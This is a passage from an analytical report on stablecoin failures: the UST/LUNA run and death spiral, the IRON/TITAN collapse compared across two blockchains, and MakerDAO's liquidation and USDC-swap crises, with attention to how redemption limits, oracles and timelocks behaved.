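Suppose each balance starts at $100 million, so that their product is 10,000 (in millions squared). Someone redeems 10 million UST, which raises the UST balance to $110 million. The LUNA balance must fall to 10,000 ÷ 110, or $90.9 million, and the holder receives the difference of $9.1 million, or 91 cents per UST. If two more people each redeem 10 million UST immediately afterward, they get 76 cents and 64 cents per UST. The program moved the balances back toward equality with each new block of transactions, so holders lost much more when they redeemed in a rush than when they redeemed gradually.

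The daily limit was the volume above which the fee started to rise. It was $400,000 at first, with a basic fee of 2% below the limit. Voters raised the limit to $20 million in February 2021 and to $135 million after the May 2021 episode, when they also cut the basic fee to 0.5%. In February 2022 they raised the limit to $293 million, more than 700 times the original amount.

These increases followed the growth of LUNA trading on outside exchanges. The developers wanted the program to handle less volume than those exchanges could, and a busier market seemed able to absorb more. But there are more buyers when prices are rising, and they can disappear in a crash, so a limit based on trading in good times is loosest just before a crash begins.

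Anyone willing to pay the higher fee could exceed the daily limit. In November 2021 voters approved Kwon's proposals to exchange 88.7 million LUNA from a community fund for UST. The exchange took a few days, at volumes far above the limit. Fees reached 30%, and the supply of UST rose from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion. This trade destroyed LUNA instead of creating it, but it showed that a high fee did not prevent trading above the limit.

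### The run of May 7 to 9, 2022

Two large wallets made the first notable withdrawals from Anchor. Liu and colleagues call them Wallet A and Wallet B, and put their combined withdrawals at 375 million UST in one passage and 400 million in another. The most important transactions on May 7 were these:

| Time | Event | Price of UST |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:00 | Wallet A moves 45 million UST from Anchor to Binance, a large exchange | Near $1 |
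| About 12:00 | Wallet B moves 175 million to Ethereum but does not sell; other large wallets start leaving Anchor | Drifts down |
| 17:00–21:30 | Wallet A sends further batches to Binance | Drifts down |
| 21:44 | Terraform removes 150 million UST from a Curve pool | Rises slightly |
| 21:48 | Wallet A withdraws another 85 million, then sells all of it on Curve in one trade | $0.992 |
| Later that evening | Other large holders sell, including 150 million by Wallet B | $0.975 |
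| Rest of the day | Terraform's trading bots buy UST | $0.995 |

The Curve pool held UST on one side and three other stablecoins on the other. Terraform withdrew UST that it planned to move to a new pool, which was due to open the following week. The withdrawal made UST scarcer in the pool, and sellers could still get just as many of the other stablecoins, so Liu and colleagues do not consider it harmful in itself. They think even a harmless event can set off a run if people are already nervous, because it gives them all something to react to at once.

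Wallet B's behavior supports this interpretation. At noon its owner moved the coins to where they could be sold, but did not start selling until other large traders had sold and the price had dropped. Someone who had already decided to sell would have done better to sell first, so the owner seems to have been waiting to see what others did.

The bots reduced the discount from 2.5 cents to half a cent that evening. They acted as a second automated stabilizer, buying UST without creating LUNA. Over the whole day, traders sold a net 200 million UST on Curve and bought a net 200 million on Binance, although the price was falling on both. The buyers on Binance may have included Terraform, ordinary investors looking for a bargain, or both.

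UST stayed close to a dollar for the next two days while Terraform and the Luna Foundation Guard defended it. According to an audit that Liu and colleagues cite, the two organizations spent about $2.5 billion buying UST and LUNA, including 80,071 of the roughly 80,300 bitcoins that the fund had held on May 6. The U.S. Attorney's Office later said that Kwon secretly controlled the supposedly independent fund and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it, but did not say how much this weakened the defense.

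UST's roughly ninefold growth cannot fully explain the different outcomes in 2021 and 2022. The four buyers of May 2021 bought about 6% of the UST in existence, while the $2.5 billion of 2022 was equal to more than 13%. Selling pressure was also much greater in 2022, when net sales on Curve reached 200 million UST in a day, compared with 25 million over several days in 2021.

Secrecy may also have helped the 2021 rescue work. Traders saw the price recover and took it as a sign of strength. In 2022 they knew that Terraform was using a reserve fund, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have doubted the defense because they could compare the fund's size with the 12 billion UST in Anchor. But a defense that works only while its size is secret is a poor safeguard, and the secret rescue of 2021 had helped UST grow too large to defend.

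On May 7, LUNA's total market value was still about $4 billion higher than UST's. The gap closed on the evening of May 9, at about the same time as withdrawals from Anchor accelerated and UST dropped to $0.75. On social media, many traders treated the closing of the gap as proof that LUNA could no longer back UST, although it has no special significance if investors have already priced in the dilution. Liu and colleagues think it may have served as a signal to run. The timing fits, but the gap closed because LUNA's price was falling, which could have frightened holders by itself.

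### Who ran first

Large depositors withdrew first and lost the least. Liu and colleagues valued the tokens at each address before the run, tracked transfers in and out, and calculated each address's loss by the end of May 13.

| UST in Anchor before the run | When they left | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | First; had withdrawn almost everything by the end of May 12 | 26% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Nearly two days later; about half remained at the end of May 12 | 60% |
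| Under 1,000 | Kept adding money until May 10; about 80% remained on May 11 | 76% |

The blockchain was public, but few people could interpret it in real time. Except among the largest depositors, those who had used several exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains lost less than others with similar balances. Many small holders bought more UST on May 8 and 9, when the price seemed to be settling just below a dollar. The reserve defense was holding the price there, so these holders were relying on apparent stability that the defense had created.

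### The death spiral of May 10 to 13

Most Anchor depositors did not redeem UST for LUNA. Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 700 million of the 12 billion UST in Anchor was redeemed, and that the rest went mainly to exchanges. The two largest redeemers were unidentified programs that bought cheap UST on Terra's main blockchain exchange and redeemed it. Panicked depositors therefore lowered the price of UST by selling it, and arbitrage traders then bought it, redeemed it for LUNA and sold the LUNA.

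Among Anchor depositors, the trading firm Alameda Research redeemed the most TerraUSD. Its close ties to the exchange FTX probably let it sell LUNA there faster and with less risk than other depositors could. Most people found redemption unattractive because of the fee and the risk that LUNA would fall before they could sell it.

Between May 7 and May 13, users redeemed 7.42 billion UST, worth $4.65 billion at market prices, or about 63 cents per coin. The limit of $293 million a day would have allowed about $2 billion over those seven days. Users redeemed more than three and a half times that amount by paying the higher fees.

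Cho measured what redeemers received, using one-minute data from May 9 until the program stopped. They lost a volume-weighted average of 32% of face value, and 94% in the worst minute. They therefore received about 68 cents per UST on average, slightly more than the 63-cent market price that Liu and colleagues' totals imply. This small gap would be expected if traders bought UST only when they could redeem it at a profit.

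At 14:00 on May 11, a trader could in principle make 7.6 cents on a UST coin that cost about 48 cents. This assumes that the trader could sell the LUNA immediately, so actual profits were smaller. Minute by minute, the redemption value and the market price had a correlation of 0.955. Cho also found that changes in redemption value helped predict the market price at every delay from one to ten minutes, while changes in the market price mostly did not help predict redemption value at delays of four minutes or more. This suggests that the fee held down UST's price, but does not prove it, because a general panic could have moved both.

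The limit did not protect LUNA either, because it was set in dollars. Ignoring the fee, redeeming $293 million of UST creates the following number of tokens:

| Price of LUNA | LUNA created |
|---|---|
| $80 | 3.7 million |
| $1 | 293 million |
| $0.01 | 29 billion |
| $0.0001 | 2.9 trillion |

LUNA's supply was below 1 billion tokens on May 11, and Liu and colleagues record a supply of 5.89 trillion by May 13. A full day's redemptions would have added less than 1% to a supply of 400 million tokens at $80 each, but would have multiplied it more than 70 times at one cent each. By May 13, a token cost a tiny fraction of a cent. At $0.0001 each, less than $600 million of redemptions would create 5.89 trillion tokens.

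The dollar limit allowed more dilution as LUNA's price fell. A limit in tokens would have prevented this but made it harder for UST holders to exit. With a cap of 3.7 million LUNA a day, they could have redeemed only $37,000 of UST a day once LUNA reached one cent. Either kind of limit affects how UST holders and LUNA owners share the losses but does not eliminate them.

### Proposal 1164

On May 11, with the redemption fee at about 40%, Kwon publicly backed Proposal 1164, which would have raised the daily limit on UST redemptions from $293 million to about $1.2 billion. The proposal would have doubled the size of the virtual pool and halved the time it took to recover. A pool twice the size can absorb twice as many redemptions at a given fee, and one that recovers twice as fast can do so twice as often.

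Kwon argued that UST could not return to a dollar until everyone who wanted to leave had left. On this view, the limit was prolonging the panic. Cho's results give this argument some support. If redeemers received only 60 cents, traders had no reason to pay more than that for UST, so a lower fee should have raised its price. In the earlier example, increasing the pool from $100 million to $200 million would raise the amount a third holder gets when redeeming 10 million UST from 64 to 79 cents per UST.

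The program pays redeemers in new LUNA, which somebody then has to buy. Redeeming 1,000 UST creates $600 worth of LUNA at a 40% fee and $900 worth, or 50% more, at a 10% fee. A lower fee would also have attracted people whom the higher one had deterred, including holders of the billions of UST still in Anchor. LUNA was already collapsing at the existing redemption limit, so faster redemptions would probably have sped up the death spiral.

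LUNA's price fell from about $80 to almost nothing within a week, which suggests that buyers had not already priced in the new tokens. If they had, faster redemption would have been harmless. The proposal to speed up redemption could have raised UST's price for a few hours and still left both tokens worth less by the end of the day.

The proposal was never tested because it could not take effect in time. Votes on Terra lasted a week, so even a vote that opened on May 7, the first day of the run, would have ended on May 14, a day after the program stopped redeeming UST. The delay kept people from repairing the program, but in this case it probably also kept them from making things worse.

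### Voting control and the chain halt

Terra gave LUNA holders one vote for each coin they had staked, meaning locked up to help secure the network. These votes determined who ran the blockchain and what its rules were. Buying 300 million LUNA would have cost $24 billion at $80 each, but only $3 million at one cent. A person could also get LUNA by redeeming UST, which created new coins and diluted everyone else's voting power.

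Liu and colleagues found that Terraform responded by redeeming a large amount of its own UST for LUNA to keep its dominant position. This added to the LUNA supply that was causing the problem.

On May 12 the validators, who ran the computers that kept the ledger, stopped the blockchain. They said LUNA had become so cheap that an attacker could buy control of the network. They restarted it within hours, after a software change that blocked new staking, so newly created tokens could not be used to vote. Redemptions continued after the restart.

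The validators stopped the chain again early on May 13. The last block in Cho's data is from 01:58 UTC that day. When the validators restarted the chain, they disabled swaps between UST and LUNA, which ended the creation of new LUNA. By the end of the day, UST was below 20 cents and fewer than 2 billion UST remained in Anchor.

Terra had no automatic mechanism to stop redemptions if LUNA's supply or price passed some threshold. Validators eventually stopped redemptions outside the normal voting process, by agreeing among themselves to change the software they ran. They could act within hours, but they first acted on the sixth day of the run, after LUNA had lost more than 99% of its value.

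### Attack or loss of confidence

Some people blame the collapse on a deliberate attack, like George Soros's bet against the British pound in 1992. They say a large trader sold 85 million UST on Curve to break the peg and frighten other holders into selling. Cho accepts that an attack may have started the collapse but considers the design of the redemption system a key cause. Liu and colleagues conclude that the run came from growing doubts that the system could last rather than targeted manipulation by a single entity.

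The size and timing of the sale suggest that a loss of confidence, rather than an attack, caused the collapse. The sale amounted to less than 0.5% of all UST and lowered the price by less than a cent. Terraform's bots undid most of that evening's fall, and the peg held for another two days. Depositors had also been leaving Anchor faster since April. An attacker who understood how nervous everyone was could still have made the sale, but a system that such a small sale could bring down would probably have failed eventually.

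Terraform co-founder Do Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025, and in December a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he lied when he claimed that the program had restored UST's peg by itself in May 2021, and that much of UST's growth followed his deceptions. The fraud limits what Terra can show about automated stabilizers, because an honestly described system might never have grown so large. But it did not change the redemption rule, which the program followed throughout the collapse.

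The administrator winding up Terraform has also sued two trading firms. Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Faces $4 Billion Terraform Administrator Suit* (2025) reports that he accuses Jump of manipulating the market, profiting illegally and helping to accelerate the collapse. Jump called the suit an attempt to avoid paying Terraform's $4.4 billion SEC penalty. Investors have brought their own cases. In January 2026 a California court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Jump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Escapes Investor Suit Over Crypto Collapse for Now* (2026). Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims* reports that in a separate proposed class action, Jump must answer most of the investors' claims, though the ruling does not decide whether they are true.

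The other firm is Jane Street, which people have publicly linked to Wallet A. The administrator sued it in February 2026 for allegedly using confidential information to sell UST just before the collapse. DL News' *Jane Street dismisses insider trading allegations over role in $40bn Terra collapse* describes the alleged source as a backchannel between a Jane Street employee and Terraform, where the employee had once interned. Jane Street replies that it sold its 85 million UST because the peg was weakening, and that it did so ten minutes after Terraform's withdrawal from the Curve pool was publicly visible. It also bet against UST and LUNA from May 8, and denies using inside information for those trades.

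In April Jane Street asked the court to dismiss the case. The administrator opposed the request in June, arguing that the firm was liable both as an insider and as a recipient of tips (Price, 2026, *Jane Street Used Tips To Dodge Losses, Terraform Says*). If he is right, Jane Street had an unfair advantage in getting out early. But that would not prove that its sale caused the collapse, since an insider might have sold because the system was already failing.

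## The IRON collapse as a natural experiment

Eleven months before UST collapsed, a smaller stablecoin called IRON went through a death spiral in a single day. Its developer, Iron Finance, ran the same code on two blockchains, Polygon and Binance Smart Chain, but IRON lost its peg only on Polygon. Economists call such a comparison a natural experiment because researchers did not choose which system came under pressure.

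### How IRON worked

By June 2021, USDC backed about 75% of each IRON on Polygon, and TITAN, Iron Finance's own token, backed the rest. To create, or mint, one IRON, a user paid 75 cents of USDC and 25 cents' worth of TITAN, and the program destroyed the TITAN. Redeeming one IRON returned 75 cents of USDC and 25 cents' worth of newly created TITAN. *IRON.FINANCE* (raccooneu, 2021), a users' guide from six days before the collapse, lists fees of 0.3% for minting and 0.4% for redeeming.

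These reserves should have made IRON safer than UST. Redeeming a dollar of UST created a dollar's worth of new tokens, but redeeming a dollar of IRON created only 25 cents' worth. If p is again the effect of sales on the backing token's price and h is the holders' reaction to a fall, the loop gain becomes

g = 0.25 × p × h × S/M,

or a quarter of what it would be without reserves.

The program used TITAN's average market price over the previous ten minutes instead of its current price, whereas Terra's oracle was about a minute behind the market.

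A second rule adjusted the share of USDC that users had to pay in when they minted IRON. The program lowered the share by 0.25 percentage points if IRON's average price over the past hour was above a dollar, and raised it by the same amount if the average was below a dollar. This share applied only to minting. Redeemers received USDC according to how much the program actually held for each coin in circulation, which was also about 75 cents.

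The program began by requiring 100% USDC and lowered the share as demand grew. As yyctrader explains in *Iron Finance Implodes After ‘Bank Run’*, this created a feedback loop that amplified growth. Each new IRON required more TITAN, so people bought TITAN and its price rose. Iron Finance paid depositors in TITAN, so the higher price made their rewards more valuable and attracted more money. At the peak, it paid out more than $45 million of TITAN a day.

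TITAN's price rose more than 600% in the week before the collapse. Adams and Ibert think this was partly because the investor Mark Cuban had mentioned the project on his blog. The rule had therefore run down IRON's reserves while confidence was high, much as Terra's voters loosened their redemption limit while trading was busy.

### June 16, 2021

Forkast's *Iron Finance’s DeFi bank run* quotes Iron Finance's own account of the day. Around 10:00 UTC, some large holders withdrew from a pool where people traded IRON for USDC. They exchanged their TITAN for IRON and sold the IRON for USDC on the open market instead of redeeming it. IRON slipped below a dollar, and TITAN fell from $65 to $30 in two hours. Over the next hour TITAN climbed back to $52 and IRON returned to its peg.

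IRON had recovered from similar scares before. Finematics' *Bank Run in DeFi* suggests that these recoveries gave users false confidence in the design, as the May 2021 recovery did for UST.

Around 15:00, a few large holders started selling again. This time many other users panicked, redeemed their IRON and sold the TITAN they received. Iron Finance bought TITAN with spare reserves, which raised its price only briefly. By 11 a.m. in New York the next day, TITAN was trading at $0.000000024, as Morris (2021) reports in *Even billionaire Mark Cuban is feeling the heat of the crypto crash*.

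IRON fell as low as 58 cents and then settled at about 75 cents, roughly the value of the USDC backing each token. UST, whose redemption program held no such reserves, ended up below 20 cents. The USDC therefore limited IRON holders' losses, though it did not protect TITAN holders.

The largest accounts left first, as they later did on Terra. Adams and Ibert sorted accounts by how much IRON they held at the start of the day. By the next morning, the largest tenth had sold almost all of theirs, while smaller accounts had bought more. In *Digital money creation and algorithmic stablecoin run*, Saengchote and Samphantharak (2024) also found that the collapse hit small investors disproportionately hard.

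### The ten-minute average

Suppose TITAN has averaged $50 over the past ten minutes but has just dropped to $30. The program values 0.005 TITAN at 25 cents (0.005 × $50), but it is worth only 15 cents on the market. Anyone minting an IRON pays 75 cents of USDC and 15 cents of TITAN, and anyone redeeming one gets the same 90 cents back.

Ignoring fees, the program now holds IRON at 90 cents. If the coin trades at 95 cents, traders can mint it for 90 and sell it, which lowers the price. If it trades at 85 cents, they can buy it and redeem it for 90, which raises the price. The arbitrage works as Iron Finance designed it, but it pulls IRON toward 90 cents instead of the intended $1.

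The size of the error depends on how quickly TITAN is falling. *Melting Iron*, a newsletter article on the crash, gives the example of a 6% fall over an hour, in which someone who should receive $100 of TITAN gets about $99.50. TITAN makes up only a quarter of the payment, so the loss on each IRON is about an eighth of a cent, less than the redemption fee. Faster falls do more damage, as the table shows for a TITAN price falling at a constant percentage rate:

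| Steady fall in TITAN | Value of one IRON when redeemed, before fees |
|---|---|
| 6% in an hour | 99.9 cents |
| From $65 to $30 in two hours | 99.2 cents |
| 50% in ten minutes | 92.3 cents |
| 90% in ten minutes | 81.4 cents |

The second row matches the overall speed of TITAN's fall that morning. IRON dropped to about 90 cents, according to yyctrader, so a steady fall in TITAN cannot explain most of the discount. Either TITAN fell in sudden bursts or, as Iron Finance's account suggests, large holders pushed IRON down by selling it directly.

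*Melting Iron* argues that a ten-minute average price may suit Ethereum, where transactions often took minutes at the time, but not Polygon, where they often took seconds. Adams and Ibert point out that traders could manipulate the live price if it were used instead. Suppose TITAN is at $30 and a trader buys enough to push it briefly to $60. Minting one IRON then takes 0.0042 TITAN instead of 0.0083. Once TITAN is back at $30, those tokens are worth 12.5 cents, so the trader has paid 87.5 cents for a coin that sells for a dollar. With a ten-minute average, the trader would have to keep the price up for several minutes while other people sold TITAN.

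A live price would also have diluted TITAN faster. With TITAN at $30, a redeemer needed 0.0083 new tokens to receive the full 25 cents, two thirds more than the 0.005 that the program created using the old average of $50. Removing the delay would have given people leaving IRON a fairer price, but it would also have given each of them more new TITAN to sell, which might have sped up the death spiral.

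Iron Finance could instead have suspended minting whenever the live and average prices were far apart. That would have prevented people from minting IRON for less than a dollar, and the program would not have had to rely on the live price for payments. Someone could still have manipulated the live price to trigger the suspension, but they would have gained much less from it.

### The hundred-hour correction

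The collateral rule was supposed to make IRON safer when it lost its peg. Moving from 75% to 100% at 0.25 points an hour takes

(100 − 75) ÷ 0.25 = 100 hours,

or slightly more than four days. TITAN fell by more than half in two hours on the morning of June 16, during which the rule could have raised the requirement by only half a point. Ten hours of correction would have brought it to 77.5%.

Adams and Ibert say that moving the target to 100% could in principle have stopped the run. It would have ended the cheap minting, because new coins would have cost a full dollar of USDC. But according to raccooneu and Finematics, the target did not determine what redeemers received. With 100 million IRON in circulation and $75 million of USDC in reserve, redeemers would still have received a quarter of their payment in new TITAN, because changing the target would not have added any USDC.

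New coins minted at the higher target would have added USDC only slowly. If users had minted another 10 million IRON for a dollar each, the reserves would have been $85 million for 110 million coins, or about 77 cents per coin. Full backing required someone to contribute 25 cents for every coin already in circulation. A faster rule could not have supplied that money. If it had moved equally fast in both directions, it would also have reduced the reserves faster during the boom.

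Iron Finance had some spare reserves but spent them on TITAN. Adding the same money to the USDC backing would have raised the amount every IRON holder could recover, although it would not have supported TITAN's price.

### Two explanations of the broken peg

Adams and Ibert blame the ten-minute average, as does Iron Finance, but they describe different trades. According to Adams and Ibert, users minted IRON cheaply because the program overvalued TITAN, then broke the peg by selling the new coins. According to Iron Finance, users redeemed IRON and flooded the market with new TITAN.

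Minting and redeeming cannot both be profitable at the same moment. In the $50 and $30 example, minting is profitable only when IRON is above 90 cents, and redeeming only when it is below. But both prices moved constantly over the afternoon, so traders could have switched between minting and redeeming. Frightened holders may also have redeemed without seeking a profit.

The two accounts are compatible because they mainly explain different prices. Minting adds to the supply of IRON, which pushes its price down. Minting also destroys TITAN, which many minters have to buy first, so it should support TITAN's price. Cheap minting can therefore explain the broken peg but not TITAN's collapse. Redemptions explain the collapse better because they created TITAN that people then sold.

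Some popular accounts exaggerate the profit from redeeming. Both yyctrader and Finematics describe traders buying IRON at 90 cents and redeeming it for 75 cents of USDC and 25 cents of TITAN. But if TITAN's average price is $50 and its market price is $30, the TITAN they receive is worth only 15 cents and they make nothing. Traders make the ten cents only if TITAN has stopped falling for long enough for the average to catch up with the market price.

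The final supply of TITAN is weak evidence for Iron Finance's explanation, because it shows little about how many people were redeeming while TITAN still cost tens of dollars. Supply reached 33 trillion tokens by yyctrader's count, although the planned maximum was 1 billion, but most of those tokens could have been created after TITAN had lost nearly all its value. At $0.000000024 per TITAN, redeeming one IRON creates about 10 million TITAN, so redeeming about 3 million IRON would be enough to create all 33 trillion.

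A minute-by-minute count of minting and redemption would show which explanation is right, but Adams and Ibert's charts instead show prices, trading volume and changes in account balances. Saengchote (2021), in *A DeFi Bank Run*, concludes that the incentives meant to defend the peg made the collapse worse, which fits both explanations.

### The same code on another blockchain

On Binance Smart Chain, IRON used a dollar-backed coin called BUSD in place of USDC and a token called STEEL in place of TITAN. Iron Finance issued both STEEL and TITAN, and the minting and redemption rules were the same on both chains. Nobody could trade the two versions of IRON against each other, so selling on Polygon did not directly lower the price on Binance. Adams and Ibert therefore treat the Binance version as a "natural control group."

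If people had simply lost trust in Iron Finance or its mechanism, both versions should have failed. But IRON on Binance kept its peg. STEEL fell on June 16, though less sharply than TITAN and with less trading. Adams and Ibert conclude that the surge in TITAN's price and the large sales that followed were important causes of the run. The sellers were presumably investors taking profits.

According to Mahrous and colleagues, Saengchote and Samphantharak detected several bubble-like patterns before the collapse and argued that coins that rely on a second token without collateral are inherently prone to them.

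The comparison shows that the code did not make a collapse inevitable that day, but not that the code was safe. Because both blockchains ran the same design, the comparison provides some evidence about the trigger but none about whether a different design would have survived the selling on Polygon. Most likely, the design could turn a large enough wave of selling into a death spiral, and only TITAN faced such a wave.

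Events on Polygon itself support this. TITAN fell by more than half in the morning and recovered, then collapsed in the afternoon under the same rules. In the morning, the large holders sold IRON on the open market, which did not create any TITAN. In the afternoon, many users redeemed IRON instead. In the formula, h rose, and the loop gain probably rose from below one to above one. The afternoon sellers had also just watched TITAN halve, which may have made them quicker to leave.

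The Binance comparison is limited evidence because it involves only one pair of systems, and nobody assigned the boom to Polygon at random. The investors, rewards and amount of money may all have differed, and Adams and Ibert do not give the size or collateral ratio of the Binance version. If it had more reserves per coin, its peg would have been easier to defend. STEEL's smaller fall is also consistent with some loss of trust, even if that alone cannot explain TITAN's fall.

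A better test of the design would expose different rules to the same shock. The closest available case is Frax, the stablecoin whose design Iron Finance copied. Frax was still holding its peg when IRON collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Kazemian, told Forkast that Iron Finance had used a basic early version of the design and left out the safeguards against a run. Kazemian had a commercial reason to distance Frax from IRON. Frax also had not gone through the same boom and sell-off, so its survival is only weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

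The Binance version shows that a track record can mislead people deciding whether to trust an automated stabilizer. On June 16, its operators could have pointed to a working peg while identical code was failing elsewhere.

### The failed redemptions and the timelock

When TITAN's price came close to zero, the redemption program canceled every attempted redemption, so holders could not get their USDC even though it was still there. The program calculated the TITAN payment by dividing by TITAN's price, so the redemptions probably failed because the recorded price was zero, which made the division impossible.

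Accounts differ on whether the halt in redemptions was deliberate. yyctrader reports that redemptions stopped while the team analyzed the situation, but Iron Finance says TITAN's low price made the program reject them. If Iron Finance is right, IRON had an accidental tripwire. It stopped the creation of new TITAN, but only after there was almost no value left to protect, and it also blocked the USDC payments that were keeping IRON's price from falling further. NBC Chicago quotes portfolio manager Mati Greenspan as saying that nobody had audited the code or properly stress-tested the system.

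Iron Finance could not repair the program immediately because of a timelock, a compulsory wait between approving a change and its taking effect. On June 17 the project announced that holders would have to wait 12 hours, in a post that CryptoPotato (2021) reproduces. A week earlier, the users' guide had given a minimum of 24 hours. Redemptions were due to resume at 17:00 UTC but were still not working when CoinDesk published *In Token Crash Postmortem* (2021). The team later fixed the problem, and holders could recover about 75 cents per coin.

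The wait harmed people who sold before the repair. Someone who sold 1,000 IRON at the lowest price received $580, while someone who waited could redeem the same coins for about $750. Adams and Ibert suggest that investors overreacted by selling IRON for less than the value of its USDC. Some surely did, and yyctrader saw many users who did not understand what backed their coins. But some discount was reasonable while redemptions were broken, because a buyer at 58 cents had to trust that Iron Finance would fix the program and that the USDC would still be there.

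In an ordinary bank run, a pause can protect slower depositors by stopping faster ones from withdrawing all the cash. This pause had no such benefit. If 100 coins are backed by $75 of USDC and holders redeem 40, they take $30 and leave $45 for the other 60, which is still 75 cents each. Redeeming early helped only with the part of the payment made in TITAN, which was already worthless.

The timelock did protect holders against theft by the developers. Crypto developers sometimes disappear with their users' money, and many people suspected Iron Finance of doing so. Developers who could change the program instantly could also have used that power to take the remaining USDC. The 12-hour wait gave outsiders time to inspect the change and object. No evidence has emerged that Iron Finance tried to take the money, so this protection had no known effect on June 17.

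The wait did more harm than good that day, but removing the timelock would have been a poor remedy. The developers could have written a rule in advance that paid out only the USDC when TITAN's price reached zero. Holders could then have redeemed their IRON without waiting for anyone to change the program, and the timelock would still have protected the reserves.

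## How collateral and liquidation rules behaved in four price shocks

UST and IRON collapsed because their programs paid departing holders in newly created tokens. A system with enough collateral avoids that problem, but it has to sell a borrower's collateral when the loan becomes unsafe. Those sales can lower the collateral's price and make other loans unsafe.

The program that does the selling is called a liquidation engine. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) gives an example from a futures exchange. A trader puts up $1,000 of collateral for a $10,000 position that gains when a token's price rises. A 10% fall would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange closes the position after a 9% fall, while $100 is left. If the exchange finds a buyer only after a 12% fall, the position has lost $1,200, and somebody else has to bear the $200 that the collateral doesn't cover.

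The loop gain depends on how far a forced sale lowers the price and how many more positions that fall makes unsafe. Suppose $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by 1%, and a 1% fall forces the sale of another $40 million. The gain is 0.4, so the selling dies away. If most buyers withdraw, the same $100 million might lower the price by 3% and force the sale of another $120 million. The gain is then 1.2, and the selling grows until buyers return or no unsafe positions remain.

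A liquidation engine needs buyers and an accurate price for the collateral. Buyers were missing in March 2020. In the next three shocks, much of the trouble came from the price the engine used.

### March 2020: auctions with almost no bidders

When a Dai borrower's Ether lost too much value, MakerDAO's program auctioned it for Dai, then destroyed that Dai to cancel the debt. The bidders were automated trading programs called keepers, and the design relied on competition among them to bring the winning bid close to the market price.

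On March 12, 2020, Ether fell 43%, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* So many people tried to move money that the Ethereum network became congested and fees soared. Many borrowers could not add collateral in time. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 loans. Only about four operators were running keepers, the bots that bid in these auctions. The Maker Foundation, which supported the project, ran one, but technical problems kept it from bidding for several hours. Another operator ran out of Dai. The remaining two offered close to zero, and some of those bids won because nobody else was bidding.

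A borrower whose Ether sold for nothing lost all of it. The auction also raised no Dai to destroy, so the borrowed Dai stayed in circulation with no collateral backing it. MakerDAO put the shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai, and Glassnode put it at $4.5 million. MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether the bidders had planned an attack.

Keepers needed Dai to bid with, and borrowers needed it to repay their loans. Their competition helped push Dai up to nearly $1.13, much as Klages-Mundt and Minca's model had predicted. The rising price made both bidding and repayment more expensive.

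Congestion also delayed the oracle's price updates. Late prices usually make a stabilizer work less well, but this delay probably helped because it slowed sales that had no buyers. According to MakerDAO, it gave borrowers more time to add collateral and keepers more time to find Dai before the next wave of auctions.

MakerDAO covered the shortfall by creating 20,980 MKR, its voting token, and selling them for 5.3 million Dai. Terra also covered its debts by creating tokens, but MakerDAO's shortfall was a fixed amount. If the price of MKR had fallen, MakerDAO would have had to sell more tokens, but the fall would not have made Dai holders redeem.

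Voters also changed the auction settings to suit what the Ethereum network could handle. These settings matter because a bid of zero wins only if no rival manages to bid before the auction ends. A longer auction gives rivals more time but exposes the program to further falls in the price of Ether. The Foundation said it would continue to advise on several matters, including tools for freezing liquidations. A freeze involves the same trade-off, since it prevents giveaways but leaves unsafe loans open.

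Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that the mechanism worked well most of the time but could not operate normally that day. Its ordinary record had given little warning, because auctions in a calm market don't show what happens when thousands start at once and all the bidders need the same scarce coin.

### March 2023: a fixed price for USDC

After the 2020 crash, voters also allowed borrowers to use USDC as collateral, so that Dai would depend less on crypto prices. MakerDAO later added a program that exchanged USDC and Dai one for one. The program had no oracle and treated each USDC as worth a dollar.

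Circle, which issues USDC, kept $3.3 billion, about 8% of its reserves, at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed on March 10, 2023, Circle could not withdraw the money. It also stopped most redemptions over the weekend because banks were closed, and USDC fell as low as 86 cents.

Suppose USDC costs 90 cents. A trader buys 1,000 for $900, swaps them for 1,000 Dai and profits by selling the Dai for more than 90 cents each. Traders can repeat this until Dai also costs 90 cents. Du and colleagues found that traders put about 1 billion USDC into the program on each of March 10 and 11. Borrowers were buying cheap Dai to repay their loans, as the original design intended, but the swap created far more Dai than these repayments destroyed.

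The only safeguard was a daily cap of 950 million on the swap between Dai and USDC. The two coins fell together while the swap was open. Once traders had used up the cap, USDC kept falling and a gap opened between the prices, which closed when the swap reopened. This is good evidence that the swap transmitted the fall to Dai, because a general loss of confidence in Dai would not have stopped and started with the swap.

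MakerDAO had similar one-for-one swaps for two smaller stablecoins, USDP and GUSD, which had no direct exposure to the failed bank. Traders bought cheap Dai, swapped it for those coins, and sold them. They took out more than 400 million USDP, over half of the total supply. USDP fell to about 91 cents and GUSD to about 96.

MakerDAO's voters reacted quickly, but a timelock held up their decision:

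| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, March 10, 10 p.m. | Circle announces that it cannot reach the $3.3 billion |
| Saturday morning | MakerDAO's risk team proposes emergency limits, and voters approve them in just over two hours |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | US authorities announce that they will protect all the bank's depositors |
| Monday, 12:14 p.m. | The limits are due to take effect, as Unchained (2023) reported |

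MakerDAO's *Emergency Parameter Changes* (2023) describes a vote that cut the daily cap on USDC from 950 million to 250 million and introduced a 1% fee. At a USDC price of 90 cents, the fee would have done little to deter traders, who could still turn $900 of USDC into 990 Dai. The lower cap could have kept out up to 700 million USDC a day. The vote also shortened future timelocks from 48 hours to 16.

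Like Iron Finance's, this timelock gave people time to stop a malicious change. The Block's *MakerDAO voting to limit dai volatility during market emergencies* explains that they could shut the system down if someone gained enough votes to pass such a change. But the same delay applied to a proposal that would empty the reserves and one that would only stop the program from taking in more USDC.

MakerDAO's *Emergency PSM Changes* (2023) proposed a narrower exemption on March 14. It would let voters set the debt ceiling of a chosen swap to zero without waiting, which stops the program from creating more Dai through that swap but doesn't let anyone take the reserves. A hostile majority could still use it to close the swaps, but that is much less harmful than theft. Two weeks later, MakerDAO (2023) proposed removing the 1% fee and raising the cap to 400 million, less than half its previous level.

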